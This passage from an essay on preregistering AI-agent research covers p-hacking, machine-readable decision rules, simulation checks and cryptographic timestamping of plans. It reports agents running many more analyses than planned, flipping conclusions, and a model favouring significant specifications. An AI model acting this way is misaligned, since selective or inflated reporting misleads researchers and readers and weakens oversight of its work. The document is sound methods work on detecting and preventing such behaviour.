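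Balani and Panda removed the analysis step. They gave a language model fixed summaries of invented results and varied only the instructions for describing them, collecting 480 responses. A second language model judged each response against the correct interpretation. The researchers expected that pressure could push the model in either direction. The judge flagged only five responses for making a result sound more positive than the data allowed, a minority of the errors.

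When asked for brutal criticism, the model cast doubt on a strong, genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses. Among other things, it questioned the sample size and the suspiciously uniform effects. Some of these doubts would be fair questions about a real study, so the judge may have been too strict. When the study was too small to settle the question, the prompt that pressed for positive findings produced wrong answers in all 30 responses. In most of them, the model declined to claim an effect but called the result a credible null, although the data could not distinguish between no effect and one the study had missed. A verdict rule should therefore say what would count as evidence of no effect and what would leave the question open. Otherwise, an agent reviewing someone else's work, or trying hard to appear rigorous, can err in the opposite direction from p-hacking, by doubting real effects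 or reporting nulls that the data don't support.

### Who pays when an agent breaks its word

Concern for reputation keeps a researcher to a promise only if she expects to suffer for breaking it. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Jann Spiess built a formal model of when such a promise, made as a pre-analysis plan, is useful. In it, an analyst sees the data and chooses which statistics to report to a decision-maker, such as a drug regulator or journal editor, who cannot check whether anything was left out.

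Plans matter in this model when the two parties differ in both interests and information. A decision-maker who wants the same thing as the analyst can trust the analyst's selection, and one who knows as much as the analyst can specify the test herself. When interests and information both differ, a message sent before the analyst sees the data lets the decision-maker use the analyst's expertise and guards against selective reporting. For hypothesis tests, Kasy and Spiess show that the best rule is for the analyst to register a valid test and for the decision-maker to assume the worst about any planned statistic the analyst leaves out.

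Suppose the economist who studies the minimum wage registers a plan to claim job losses only if both employment and hours worked fall significantly. If she reports employment alone, the reader assumes that hours did not fall significantly and rejects the claim. She gains nothing by hiding the bad result, and the penalty, losing the finding, doesn't require anyone to decide whether she acted dishonestly.

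Readers don't know what the economist chose to leave out, and if she uses an AI agent, she may not know what it tried. She may want the truth, while the agent acts on an instruction to find something interesting. A plan can therefore protect both her and her readers from selective reporting.

Sanctions cannot deter the agent itself. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, no run had any memory of an earlier one, so a penalty for one run could not have deterred the next. A developer could retrain the model, but a single misleading economics paper is unlikely to do a large AI company much harm. Journals can, however, refuse or retract the work of the economist whose name is on the paper, and that prospect gives her a reason to check what the agent did.

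This works only if others hold her responsible. If readers accept "the agent did it", dishonest researchers gain an excuse they never had before. The reworded prompt in Asher's experiment shows how easily a user can get an agent to run a search without explicitly asking for one. Kasy and Spiess's rule removes this excuse because the claim fails no matter who left out the result. Someone must still compare the paper with the plan, and Goldacre's team found two leading medical journals unwilling to act even when someone else had already done so.

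### When another analysis costs a dollar

Vaccaro argues that the risk of an undisclosed search depends jointly on how easy it is to try another version and how many defensible versions there are. Experiments on human participants offer many choices, but recruiting and paying people limits how many a researcher can try. Testing a machine learning system on a standard benchmark is easy, but the fixed test set and metric leave less to vary. Experiments on AI agents offer many choices, and each is easy to try.

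The 2,430 versions in her anchoring simulation came from combining nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. For each version, she computed an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when the estimate moves towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, while the models' scores ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different families that behave like people and present them as a robustness check, even though most of the other versions would give different results.

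The range overstates what a p-hacker could do with a single hypothesis, because some of the versions differ in substance. A small model and a large one may really respond differently to an anchor, and the same model may respond differently to near and distant anchors. An honest researcher could report all of these differences as findings. But a paper that used three hand-picked examples to make a claim about language models in general would still mislead its readers.

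Horton and colleagues see little point in registering a one-dollar, 30-second experiment, and they are partly right, because rerunning it is cheaper and more convincing than inspecting a registry. A researcher testing an effect that doesn't exist would need 20 attempts on average to get a significant result, costing 20 dollars and taking ten minutes. A sceptic could rerun the published experiment for one more dollar, and a false positive would usually fail to replicate.

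Rerunning a study does not help when the researcher selected an unusual setup in which the effect is real. If one model with one prompt reliably shows anchoring, a sceptic who reruns that setup will find anchoring again and learn nothing about the setups where it was absent. Vaccaro similarly points out that others can use shared code to reproduce the published analysis, but can't see from it which prompts and models the researcher tried and abandoned. She adds that few reviewers have the time or money to test the alternatives themselves.

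Vaccaro also compares the situation with meta-analysis, in which researchers combine the results of existing studies. They can redo such an analysis endlessly with almost no effort, by changing which studies they include or which outcomes they count. Many in the field now endorse registering the plan first in PROSPERO, a registry for such reviews, though their endorsement doesn't prove that registration reduces bias there. The comparison fits an agent analysing the economist's files better than it fits Horton's experiments, because the data are fixed in both a meta-analysis and the economist's files.

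Agents can run many more analyses when nothing limits them. Alizadeh and colleagues estimated how many statistical models each plan implied and compared that with the number run. The human teams planned about ten on average and ran nearly twice as many as planned. Claude Code planned about 20 and ran 53, with one run reaching 107. Codex planned about 19 and ran 18, but individual runs ranged from two to 58. The extra models aren't evidence of p-hacking, since many were probably robustness checks and the estimates stayed broadly in line with those of the human teams, but they do leave more results to choose from.

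A vague plan that did little to prevent false positives in human research would probably do even less for agents, because a person's limited time also restricts how many analyses they try. Suppose a plan leaves three yes-or-no choices open, which allows eight different analyses. A busy researcher might try two of them, while an agent could run all eight. If the analyses were independent and there were no effect, the chance of at least one false positive at a 5% significance threshold would be about 10% for the researcher and 34% for the agent.

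Because agents are cheap to rerun, a user can also search for a result she likes without telling any agent to search. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same data on trading in SPY, a US stock market fund, and the same six hypotheses about how market quality had changed. The agents chose substantially different measures. For example, some measured trading volume in dollars and others in shares. A user could therefore start twenty agents, let each write a plan and follow it faithfully, and publish only the result she likes, and every plan would pass inspection. Maziarz's worry about twenty teams testing the same false hypothesis therefore also applies to one person running twenty agents.

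### Finding the breach

Checking a human researcher's paper against its plan is slow and often inconclusive. Goldacre's team could see only what the researchers had chosen to publish. The software running an agent can save every command, each version of the code and all the output, including analyses left out of the paper. This record is the strongest reason to expect preregistration to work better for agents than it has for people.

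Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found that the faults they were looking for were far easier to detect with access to the logs and code than from the finished paper alone. They recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any AI-generated research. Software can also do part of the comparison between plans and conclusions. Alizadeh and colleagues used automated pattern matching to look for decision rules in 240 plans and conclusions, then audited the classifications by hand.

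A log shows which analyses the agent ran and in what order, but not whether the agent would have kept its first analysis if the result had been different. Researchers can test this with an agent, though not with a person, by changing the data slightly, running the agent again and checking whether it makes the same choice. Gunsilius and colleagues detected GPT-6-Luna's preference for significant analyses this way. A log also helps only if it reaches the reader intact, and the user usually controls the machine that stores it and can delete inconvenient sessions. If a user runs an agent twenty times and publishes one run, even a complete log of that run does not cover the other nineteen.

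Such checks could be tried on the large body of agent-written research from the Social Catalyst Lab's Project APE. Its agents write economics papers that estimate the effects of policies from real data, with no human guidance, and they commit a research plan before starting the analysis. The economist Scott Cunningham used Claude Code to extract 651 of these papers and sent them to OpenAI's systems for analysis, for a post on whether the agents p-hack, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026). Much of his interest was in rhetoric and in how the agents think research should be presented. Checking all 651 papers by hand at the pace of Goldacre's team would take 651 to about 4,600 hours.

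Someone who reads many finished papers can spot a surplus of results just past the significance threshold, or the same persuasive phrases repeated across papers. But they need to compare each paper with its committed plan to tell whether the agent switched outcomes. They also need the agent's logs to find out how many regressions it tried first, and a list of every run the project started, including those that never became papers, to rule out selection between runs.

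## What a plan must specify to leave no choices open

Comparing a paper with its plan can reveal a switched analysis only if the plan settles which analysis the agent should have run. A complete plan settles this for every dataset that could arrive, including one with gaps, errors or too few cases. In mathematical terms, it is a function

f : 𝒟 → {supported, refuted, inconclusive}

where 𝒟 is the set of all datasets the study could produce. Anyone who applies f to the same data gets the same verdict.

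A plan written in prose usually fits many such functions. Call that set F. If the analyst can choose from F after seeing the data D, and there is no real effect, the chance of a false positive can be as high as

Pr(f(D) = supported for at least one f in F).

This is the problem of the twenty minimum-wage analyses again, except that every analysis now complies with the registered plan.

### One sentence, twelve analyses

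Suppose the economist's agent registers the plan "test whether X and Y correlate, excluding outliers", where X is a county's minimum wage and Y is the number of teenagers employed there. The agent could define an outlier by its distance from the mean, from the median or from the middle half of the data. It could use Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, or Spearman's, which uses only their rank order. It could analyse the numbers as recorded or take logarithms first. The plan therefore permits twelve analyses, one for each combination of these choices.

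If the twelve were independent and there were no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Overlap again lowers the true figure. For example, logarithms don't change rank order, so Spearman's test gives the same answer with or without them if the agent removes outliers first. But the sentence also leaves the order of these two steps open, and different counties may count as outliers if the agent takes logarithms first.

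If a plan leaves out the direction of the effect, an agent can look at the sign of the correlation and then run a one-sided test in that direction. This choice alone gives a 10% false-positive rate. *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking* (Röseler, 2025) argues that written plans do not fully prevent p-hacking unless they include the analysis code, even for techniques as simple as correlations.

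Vaccaro suggests that researchers can register a set of specifications and a rule for combining them, so the plan doesn't have to pick one of the twelve. One rule would let the agent claim a correlation only if all twelve analyses are significant in the same direction. Another would require at least one p-value below 0.05/12, about 0.004. Both rules keep the false-positive rate at or below 5% if each test is valid, but they make a real effect harder to detect.

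A complete plan can still be invalid. For example, "Run all twelve analyses and report the smallest p-value as if it were the only one" leaves no choices open. But a reader can see that this plan is flawed and calculate its error rate.

### How much freedom written plans leave

*Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* measured how much freedom real plans leave researchers. In 2016, Marjan Bakker and colleagues sampled psychology-style preregistrations from the Center for Open Science's registry, 53 in a format with little guidance and 52 in a structured format with 26 questions and a completeness check by the Center. Coders scored each plan on 29 choices that a researcher could exploit. A choice scored 0 if the plan left it open, 1 if the plan partly restricted it, 2 if the plan allowed only one interpretation, and 3 if the plan also explicitly excluded every alternative.

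The median plan averaged 0.57 in the unstructured format and 0.81 in the structured one. The best plan in the sample averaged 1.47. The table shows six of the choices.

| Choice | Unstructured plans that left it open | Structured plans that left it open | Structured plans that fully specified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 38% | 2% | 33% |
| Outliers | 85% | 58% | 23% |
| Missing data | 81% | 29% | 6% |
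| Violated assumptions | 96% | 85% | 4% |
| Estimation method and software | 96% | 90% | 4% |
| Criteria for drawing a conclusion | 85% | 2% | 10% |

The structured format tended to help most where it included a specific question. Most researchers gave at least a partial answer to the questions about missing data and the criteria for drawing a conclusion, but most said nothing about violated assumptions or software, which the format had no questions about. Even the number of hypotheses was often unclear, and pairs of coders agreed on it only 14% of the time.

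The scoring was strict. Every plan scored 0 on preventing a switch to another primary outcome, because none explicitly ruled it out. But strict scoring cannot explain why so few plans specified how to handle missing values. Researchers also chose their own format, so more careful ones may have preferred the structured form.

Simonsohn (2024), in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique*, objects to judging plans by how much they spell out. He examined a plan that another study had scored 8 out of 100, the lowest score among plans using the short AsPredicted form. His 49-word summary of the plan named the hypothesis, the outcome, two conditions, the analysis and a target of 130 participants. That was enough to rule out four common forms of p-hacking: stopping when the result looks good, adding a convenient control variable, dropping a condition and choosing among outcomes.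 Convention settles some of the choices left unstated, since nearly all behavioural scientists use two-sided tests at the 5% level. He also argues that a preregistration is useful only if people read it, and the study he criticises had a 6,247-word plan.

Simonsohn concedes that the 49 words did not cover exclusions and that the plan described its analysis unclearly. Those gaps produced the twelve analyses above, and an agent can try all twelve in seconds. But his point about readers still holds. An agent's plan can meet both demands by pairing a one-page summary for people with code that settles everything the summary leaves out.

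### A verdict that a computer can work out

Code can specify an analysis without specifying how to interpret the result. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code's conclusions reversed while its estimates barely changed, partly because many of its plans had no decision rule. In *Improving Transparency, Falsifiability, and Rigour by Making Hypothesis Tests Machine Readable*, Lakens and DeBruine (2020) propose also coding the rule that determines whether the results support the hypothesis.

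One example is a 2002 study by DeBruine. Participants played a money game with partners whose photographs she had blended with either the participant's own face or a stranger's. She counted how often they trusted a partner to share the money and how often they repaid a partner's trust. Participants were more likely to trust partners who resembled them, but no more likely to repay their trust. DeBruine concluded that facial resemblance can increase prosocial behaviour, although she had not specified whether one effect out of two would be enough.

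The machine-readable version is a structured text file with four parts:

- **Data:** the names of four variables, which count trusting and repaying choices towards each type of partner.
- **Analyses:** two lines of code, each running a paired t-test with a 97.5% confidence interval. The interval is wider than the usual 95% because there are two tests.
- **Criteria:** whether each interval's lower end is above 0, and whether its upper end is above 0.2, the smallest difference considered worth detecting.
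- **Rules:** the prediction is supported if at least one behaviour meets both criteria, refuted if both upper ends are below 0.2, and inconclusive otherwise.

The interval for trusting was 0.02 to 0.98, so the computer returned "supported". The interval for repaying, −0.51 to 0.43, would have been inconclusive on its own. Lakens and DeBruine wrote these rules for results that were already published, so the verdict demonstrates the format but is not new evidence about faces.

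The 0.2 threshold defines when a prediction is "refuted". Without it, an analyst would have to treat a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect, as Balani and Panda's model did. The threshold also allows a statistically significant effect to count against the prediction. If both intervals ran from 0.01 to 0.15, both effects would be statistically significant but too small to matter, and the verdict would be "refuted".

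The paper's main text and code also unintentionally disagree about when the prediction is supported. The main text requires that at least one difference be above zero and that neither be statistically smaller than 0.2. Suppose trusting meets its criteria and the interval for repaying runs from −0.3 to 0.1. The prediction is then unsupported under the main text, because the difference in repaying is too small, but supported under the code, which needs only trusting to meet its criteria. This conflict didn't arise in the actual data, but a researcher who had registered only the sentence could have faced it after seeing the results.

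### Testing the plan on data with a known answer

An agent needs to test its code before the lock, but running it on the real data would reveal the result, so it can use simulated data instead. Lakens and DeBruine's software, scienceverse, generates datasets for a given design, runs the registered analyses on each and counts the verdicts. A replication guide from FORRT, a network that promotes training in open research, recommends preregistering code that researchers have tested with simulated data or test runs.

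Scrambled real data keep irregularities that simulated data usually lack. Someone who holds the economist's files could shuffle the minimum wages among the counties, which breaks any link with employment but preserves the gaps, odd codes and extreme values. The shuffle has to match how the data arose. If states set the minimum wage, all counties in a state must be shuffled as a group. Counties in the same state resemble one another, so shuffling them one by one could hide the fact that a test produces too many false positives.

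If the data contain no effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate should return "supported" in about 50 of 1,000 runs, and chance alone would rarely put the count outside 36 to 64. This check would have exposed Codex's practice of accepting a significant result on either of two measures. The agent can then add an effect of the smallest size that matters and count how often the plan detects it. It should also construct at least one dataset that leads to each verdict, to confirm that every verdict is possible.

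The code also needs instructions for trouble that the author can foresee. If the author gives none, the software's defaults fill the gap. In R, a widely used statistics language, one standard correlation function returns no answer when a value is missing, while another silently drops the incomplete pair. A plan for the economist's data might include these branches:

- If more than 10% of counties lack employment figures, return "inconclusive". Otherwise, analyse the counties with complete records.
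- If the model fails to converge, meaning that the fitting procedure stops without settling on an estimate, try a listed set of starting values. If that fails, fit a named simpler model.
- If anything else prevents the analysis from finishing, return "inconclusive".

The last branch makes the function cover every possible dataset, including those nobody anticipated. The economist can still explore such data or amend the plan, but she cannot present the result as the planned test.

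Branches can also link stages of a study. In an example from FORRT's guide, the main test counts only if a check on the experimental manipulation succeeds. Vaccaro's template allows rules such as switching to harder items if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. Branches are safest when they depend on facts that reveal nothing about the main result, such as the number of missing records. "If p is above 0.05, add control variables" is also a complete instruction, but it builds p-hacking into the plan. The no-effect simulation would show how much this rule raises the error rate.

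### What an agent's plan must add

Vaccaro designed her template for experiments in which AI agents are the subjects. How much of it applies when an agent is the analyst depends on what language models do after the plan is locked. If the agent writes the code beforehand and ordinary software then runs it, the code determines the verdict, and the model's version and prompts only help explain how the plan came about. If a model also cleans records, classifies texts or writes the conclusion after the lock, its settings can affect the verdict, so the plan must specify them.

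| Field in the template | What the researcher records | Use for an agent acting as analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier and access date, or a hash of the model file for a downloadable model | Essential if a model works after the lock |
| Prompts | Full text, including system instructions and examples | Essential after the lock; before it, shows whether the user asked for a particular answer |
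| Sampling settings | Temperature and top-p, which control randomness, and the random seed | Essential if a model works after the lock |
| Limits and retries | Maximum length, time limits and number of retries | Essential after the lock, since open-ended retries allow selection |
| Parsing and refusals | How software turns replies into data, and what happens to malformed or refused ones | Essential if a model labels data |
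| Pilot history | Prompts and models tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses | Essential, and should cover all earlier runs on the same question |
| Robustness checks | Every variant the researcher will test, with a promise to report them all | Suitable as it stands, with alternative analyses as the variants |
| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun | Unsuitable for existing data; a record of what the agent has already accessed should replace it |

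The pilot history field matters most for agents. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tried fifteen prompts before registering one. This may be legitimate development work, but the researcher may have chosen the final prompt because it gave the expected result. A user of an analyst agent would have to list her unpublished runs in this field. Vaccaro accepts that people can lie there, so the entry is more useful when someone can check it against the logs.

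A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, even with every setting fixed. Vaccaro also warns that a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its identifier, and she encourages researchers to archive all inputs and outputs. An agent's plan can go further by having the model label each text once, before any code links the labels to the outcome. Software then saves the labels, and anyone can repeat the rest of the analysis because it is ordinary calculation.

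### When the script and the registered rule differ

A plan with a clear rule and working code can still fail if the two disagree. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) reports such a case from a pilot experiment on AI agents. The pilot tested whether agents return to their earlier behaviour when a researcher restores their original self-description but leaves later material in their memory. Tallam measured how much of the behavioural change remained, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The pilot used two models from different companies and two measures of how far the wording or meaning of replies had shifted.

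Two days before the run, Tallam recorded a rule that allowed a larger study if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval exceeded 0.30 on at least one measure in both model families. But the script accepted a pass in any one of the four combinations of model and measure. Tallam committed a corrected script 42 seconds after committing the verdict.

The error did not affect the outcome, because all four combinations passed, with lower ends of about 0.72 or higher. But if only one model had passed, the script would have allowed a study that the registered rule prohibited. Tallam disclosed the error in detail.

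Comparing the script with the registered rule on every possible pattern of results would have caught this mistake. Each of the four combinations of model and measure can pass or fail, which gives 16 patterns. The script accepted 15 of them. The rule accepts nine if each model may pass on a different measure, and seven if both must pass on the same one. Its wording allows either reading, so the comparison would also have exposed that ambiguity. The agent should lock the script that produces the verdict, and the plan should specify whether the script or the prose takes precedence if they conflict.

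### A complete plan for the wrong question

An agent may be able to draft the text, code and simulations for a detailed plan in an afternoon, whereas J-PAL cites weeks for a plan written by hand. This removes a common excuse for vague plans, but a detailed plan can still specify a test that is irrelevant to the question.

In *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, Yarkoni (2020) argues that a verbal hypothesis and its statistical version must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and that most statistical tests in psychology fail this condition. The economist's agent could make the same mistake with a plan that covers every branch but compares employment before and after a wage increase only at firms present in both years. Firms that closed because of the increase would be missing. The code could correctly return "refuted" for the surviving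 firms, and the economist would still not know whether the policy cost jobs. Simulations would not reveal the problem if the agent also left closures out of them.

Tallam's work shows two more ways a precise rule can fail to test what it was meant to test. The pilot passed its test, but Tallam acknowledges that the result cannot show whether memory preserved the changed behaviour, because any change to a model's input might shift its replies by a similar amount. The plan for the larger study added a condition that restores the original description and clears the memory. The model then receives the same input as in the control condition, so the difference between the two conditions must be zero or close to it. One registered rule checks whether that difference is smaller than the one caused by editing the description, so it is almost certain to pass. Tallam noticed this, kept the rule for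 continuity and added a comparison whose result the design does not determine in advance.

Lakens and DeBruine accept that a machine-readable prediction may not be sensible, but they see the effort of writing one as useful, because a researcher who struggles to specify what would refute a prediction may realise that the idea is not ready to test. The researcher loses that warning when an agent fills in every field without difficulty. The economist can keep it by writing down part of the plan herself before the agent drafts any code, including which workers and firms her question covers, what counts as a lost job, and how small a loss would be too small to matter.

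## What hashes and timestamps prove about a plan

A complete plan helps a reader only if the economist and her agent fixed it before they had the result. A file on her own computer can't prove that, because she can rewrite the file and change its date. She could publish the plan in advance, but a competitor might then run her test first. Instead, she can publish a hash, which is a short code that fixes the plan without revealing it, and have someone else record when the hash appeared, which is called timestamping.

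### Sealing a plan

A cryptographic commitment has four steps. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 256 bits.

1. The economist's software draws a long random number, called a salt, and computes c = H(plan, salt), the hash of the plan and the salt together.
2. She publishes c and keeps the plan and the salt private.
3. After the analysis, she publishes the plan and the salt.
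4. Anyone can recompute H(plan, salt) and check that the answer is c.

The commitment is binding if she cannot produce two different plans that both open c. Such pairs must exist because there are more possible files than 256-bit values, but the best general method of finding one for SHA-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

The commitment is hiding if nobody can learn the plan from c. Nobody knows how to run SHA-256 backwards, but a competitor can guess a short plan and check the guess. Suppose the economist's plan is a single line that names one of her twenty analyses and predicts an increase or a decrease. A competitor who knows the format can hash all 40 possible lines in well under a second and see which one gives c. A salt of 256 random bits prevents this, because the competitor would have to guess the salt too.

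A long plan in free prose is hard to guess even without a salt, since a competitor would have to reproduce every character. A plan is easier to guess when an agent fills in a template with a few fixed options. If the plan is public from the start, the salt is unnecessary.

### One hash for many files

An agent's plan usually consists of several files, including the prose, analysis code, prompts and software settings. A manifest lists these files with the hash of each one, so the economist only needs to commit to the manifest's hash. If she later changes a line of code, that file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If she then edits the manifest, its hash no longer matches the one she committed to.

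A reader can check a single file against the manifest, but only by seeing the whole list. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs until one is left. For four files A, B, C and D, the final hash, called the root, is

root = H( H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)) ).

The economist can prove that C belongs to the tree by revealing C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. A reader can compute the root from these without seeing the other files. Each time the number of files doubles, the proof needs one more hash. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* describes how the software developer Peter Todd used Merkle trees to timestamp 750 million files. In a single balanced tree of that size, each proof would need about 30 hashes.

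A manifest generally suits a single study better, because readers should see every file. A Merkle tree makes it easy to reveal one file and keep the rest secret. If the economist put 100 rival plans in a tree, she could use at most seven hashes to prove that one of them was there, without revealing anything about what the others contained.

### Where the date comes from

A hash contains no date. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a way to add one. In the simplest version, a client sends a hash to a service, which attaches the time and signs both. The client doesn't have to show the document to anyone, but a corrupt service could sign a false time. Haber and Stornetta therefore had the service build each certificate partly from the one before. To backdate a document, the service would have to alter certificates that other clients already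 held.

RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, uses the simpler version, in which an authority signs the hash and the time. In a thesis on timestamping, Comandini (2018) warns that a third party could set a wrong date and presents Bitcoin as a way to avoid this.

Bitcoin stores its transactions in blocks, and each block contains the hash of the previous one. This resembles Haber and Stornetta's linked certificates, but adding a block also takes an enormous amount of computation. To alter an old block, someone would have to redo that work for it and every later block, and overtake the rest of the network.

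In a 2014 blog post, Benjamin Carlisle suggested using Bitcoin to timestamp medical protocols. A researcher hashes the protocol, uses the hash to generate a Bitcoin address and sends a small payment there. Anyone who has the protocol can regenerate the address and look up when the payment arrived. Irving and Holden (2016) demonstrated a very similar procedure in *F1000Research*, using the protocol of a completed trial. The resemblance led to a public dispute over credit, and the journal later published revised versions of the paper. The demonstration showed that the procedure works, but because the timestamp was made after the trial, it could not show what the investigators had planned beforehand.

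Paying for a separate Bitcoin transaction for every document would be expensive. OpenTimestamps, a free service that Todd announced in 2016, uses one transaction for many documents. Its public servers, called calendars, collect hashes from many users, combine them in a Merkle tree and put the root into the transaction, according to Bitcoin Institute's *Peter Todd announces OpenTimestamps* (2016). Todd says the service takes about a second to create a timestamp that third parties can verify, without waiting for a Bitcoin block. Until a block includes the root, however, the reader has to trust the calendars.

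The table compares five places where the economist could record her hash or her plan. Git, in the first row, is software that programmers use to store successive versions of their files, each saved in a "commit".

| Record | Who sets the time | What a false early date would require |
|---|---|---|
| Commit on her own computer | She does | Typing in a different date |
| Copy sent to a public code-hosting site | The site, on arrival | False records at the site, or a reader who mistakes the commit's date for the arrival date |
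| Deposit in a registry | The registry | False records at the registry |
| RFC 3161 certificate | The timestamping authority | A dishonest authority or a stolen signing key |
| OpenTimestamps proof | The makers of Bitcoin blocks | Redoing the computation behind every later block |

Each git commit contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old commit changes the hash of every later one. But a researcher can rebuild the whole history with new dates, and a reader who has never seen the original cannot tell. A copy on a public site helps because other people may have downloaded the original history and can compare it with the rebuilt one.

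Bitcoin's record is the hardest to forge, but its timestamps are imprecise because the maker of each block fills in the time. *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853* (b10c, 2026) archives a discussion of two competing blocks that reached one participant's computer 0.36 seconds apart. The computer logged the first at 11:25:51, but that block was stamped 11:28:27 and the other 11:25:04. An error of a few minutes is harmless if the economist seals her plan a week before the analysis, but an agent can seal a plan and start the analysis in the same minute.

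### A plan sealed 96 seconds before the run

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) used several of these records. The study tested whether AI agents would check an outdated inherited note before acting on it. Each agent received six notes and could look up the original records behind two of them. Agents made the decision that fitted the current record in 34 of 150 episodes when they chose which notes to check, and in 145 of 150 when the experimenter redirected one of the two lookups to the outdated note.

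Nakayashiki's study was a person's research on agents, not research by an agent, although AI assistants helped draft the plans and ran the experiments under the author's instruction. The problem of dating the plan is the same in both cases. The manifest covered 23 files, including the prompts, the hypotheses with their thresholds, the exclusion and retry rules, the list of models and the analysis script. All times are in UTC.

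| Time | Event | Whose record |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August, 58 seconds before the manifest | Pilot of 48 episodes | Nakayashiki's |
| 23:05:06 | Manifest's hash goes to the OpenTimestamps calendars | Nakayashiki's and the calendars' |
| 23:06:19 | Git commit names the manifest's hash | Nakayashiki's |
| 23:06:42 | First episode of the main run | Nakayashiki's |
| 23:13:36 | Bitcoin block 964,060 | Bitcoin's |
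| Later | Blocks 964,062 and 964,064, which anchor the hash | Bitcoin's |
| 26 August, 00:22:35 | Git commit of the main run's analysis | Nakayashiki's |
| 00:23:15 | Replication begins | Nakayashiki's |
| After these runs | Full package goes to the Open Science Framework (OSF), the Center for Open Science's platform | OSF's |

The time of block 964,060 comes from the Blockchain.com page *Bitcoin Block 964,060*. The site appears to show times in UTC, since its time for Bitcoin's first block matches the UTC time on the reference page *Genesis Block*.

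The hashes show whether anyone changed the plan later. All 23 files in the OSF deposit match the hashes in the manifest, so nobody has altered them since Bitcoin recorded the manifest's own hash. The deposit came too late to show that the plan preceded the runs. Nakayashiki acknowledges this and calls the deposit an archival record, not a preregistration.

The Bitcoin timestamps do not show that the plan came before the main run either. The anchoring blocks come after block 964,060, which is timestamped almost seven minutes after the first episode. Even allowing for Bitcoin's imprecise clock, the anchors almost certainly arrived after the run had started. *Bitcoin Block 964,193* lists a time of 20:26:17 the next evening, so blocks were arriving slightly less than ten minutes apart on average. At that pace, the anchors would have arrived at about 23:33 and 23:52.

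The main run's 1,800 episodes took at most 76 minutes, an average of about 24 a minute or more. A dishonest researcher could have inspected several hundred episodes, rewritten the plan and still had the new hash in block 964,062. Nothing suggests that Nakayashiki did this, and with a difference of 74 percentage points there would have been little reason to. But ruling it out depends on Nakayashiki's own log and on trust in the calendars. Although the program that ran the experiment would not start without the commit naming the hash, Nakayashiki controlled that program too.

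The evidence is better for the replication, which used new wording and began 69 minutes after the timestamp on block 964,060. Two more blocks almost certainly arrived in that interval. If so, Bitcoin's record of the plan predates the replication. The replication found nearly the same effect, 73 points.

None of these records rules out earlier work. Readers know about the 48-episode pilot only because Nakayashiki disclosed it, along with the one sentence of documentation that changed between the pilot and the manifest. The manifest would look the same if there had been ten undisclosed pilots, and even a small pilot can hint at an effect this large.

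Nakayashiki used stronger evidence for later experiments. In one, which repeated the main comparison with the conditions in mixed order, OSF recorded the deposit of the plan at 21:54:49 on 26 August. Nakayashiki then downloaded the deposit, checked it byte for byte against the local copy and made the first call to a model at 22:19:33. For a reader who trusts OSF's clock, this record is better evidence than the Bitcoin timestamp alone. Block 964,211, which anchors the plan, falls between block 964,193 that evening and a block timed at 07:15:19 the next morning on *Bitcoin Block 964,259*. If blocks arrived at an even pace between those two, it was mined at about 23:20, an hour after the first call.

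The time of the first call still comes from the experimenter, not from OSF's clock. Nakayashiki saved the request identifiers for each call, which the model's provider could in principle check against its own logs. If an experiment uses random seeds, a researcher can also prove that the run started after she sealed the plan, by generating the seeds from a Bitcoin block that did not yet exist when she sealed it. Nobody could have run those exact episodes before that block appeared, although the researcher could still have run the experiment beforehand with other seeds.

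For the main run, a simpler precaution would have been to wait until the anchor was complete. This usually takes a few hours, which matters little to a human team but can be longer than an agent's whole study. The software can enforce the wait by refusing to load the data until the proof is complete.

Sealing also preserves mistakes. In one of Nakayashiki's sealed scenarios, a supply contract was due to expire in three days, although moving to the alternative supplier had taken six weeks. Several agents gave the deadline as their reason for not switching. Nakayashiki found the error minutes after committing the analysis, kept the original result and ran a corrected version under a new sealed plan. Expected decisions rose from 130 to 146 out of 150. Without the sealed original, readers would have only the author's word that the correction changed a single sentence.

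### What repository history adds

Many studies of AI systems rely mainly on git history for their dates. Fujimura's agent committed its plans to git, and the 42-second gap between Tallam's verdict and the corrected script is the difference between two commit times. Commit times help readers follow an honest researcher's work, but they are weak evidence when the researcher might be dishonest.

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) ran four studies on how much the software around a language model, such as its prompts and answer-reading code, affects its scores. They recorded the hash and time of each plan in a commit, and also registered the fourth study on OSF. The fourth study's plan required them to commit one set of hashes before the first call of the replication. They missed that step, so they reported all of that study's results as descriptive, not confirmatory. The OSF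 registration could not make up for the missed step, because a registration dates only its own contents.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) release their preregistration with the code for 18,000 test missions and report that a registered hypothesis failed. Readers can compare the plan with the paper, but a file released alongside the results does not by itself prove when it was written.

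reproducible-science's *prereg*, a free command-line tool, adds outside evidence to git history. Its documentation warns that whoever holds a repository can rewrite its history. The user writes a plan under 27 headings taken from OSF's form and commits it. The "freeze" command then does the following:

- It hashes the whole file and records the commit, the time and what the author claims to have seen so far.
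- It makes the plan read-only.
- It sends the hash to the OpenTimestamps calendars. The user has no option to skip this step, but if the computer is offline the tool marks the timestamp as owed.

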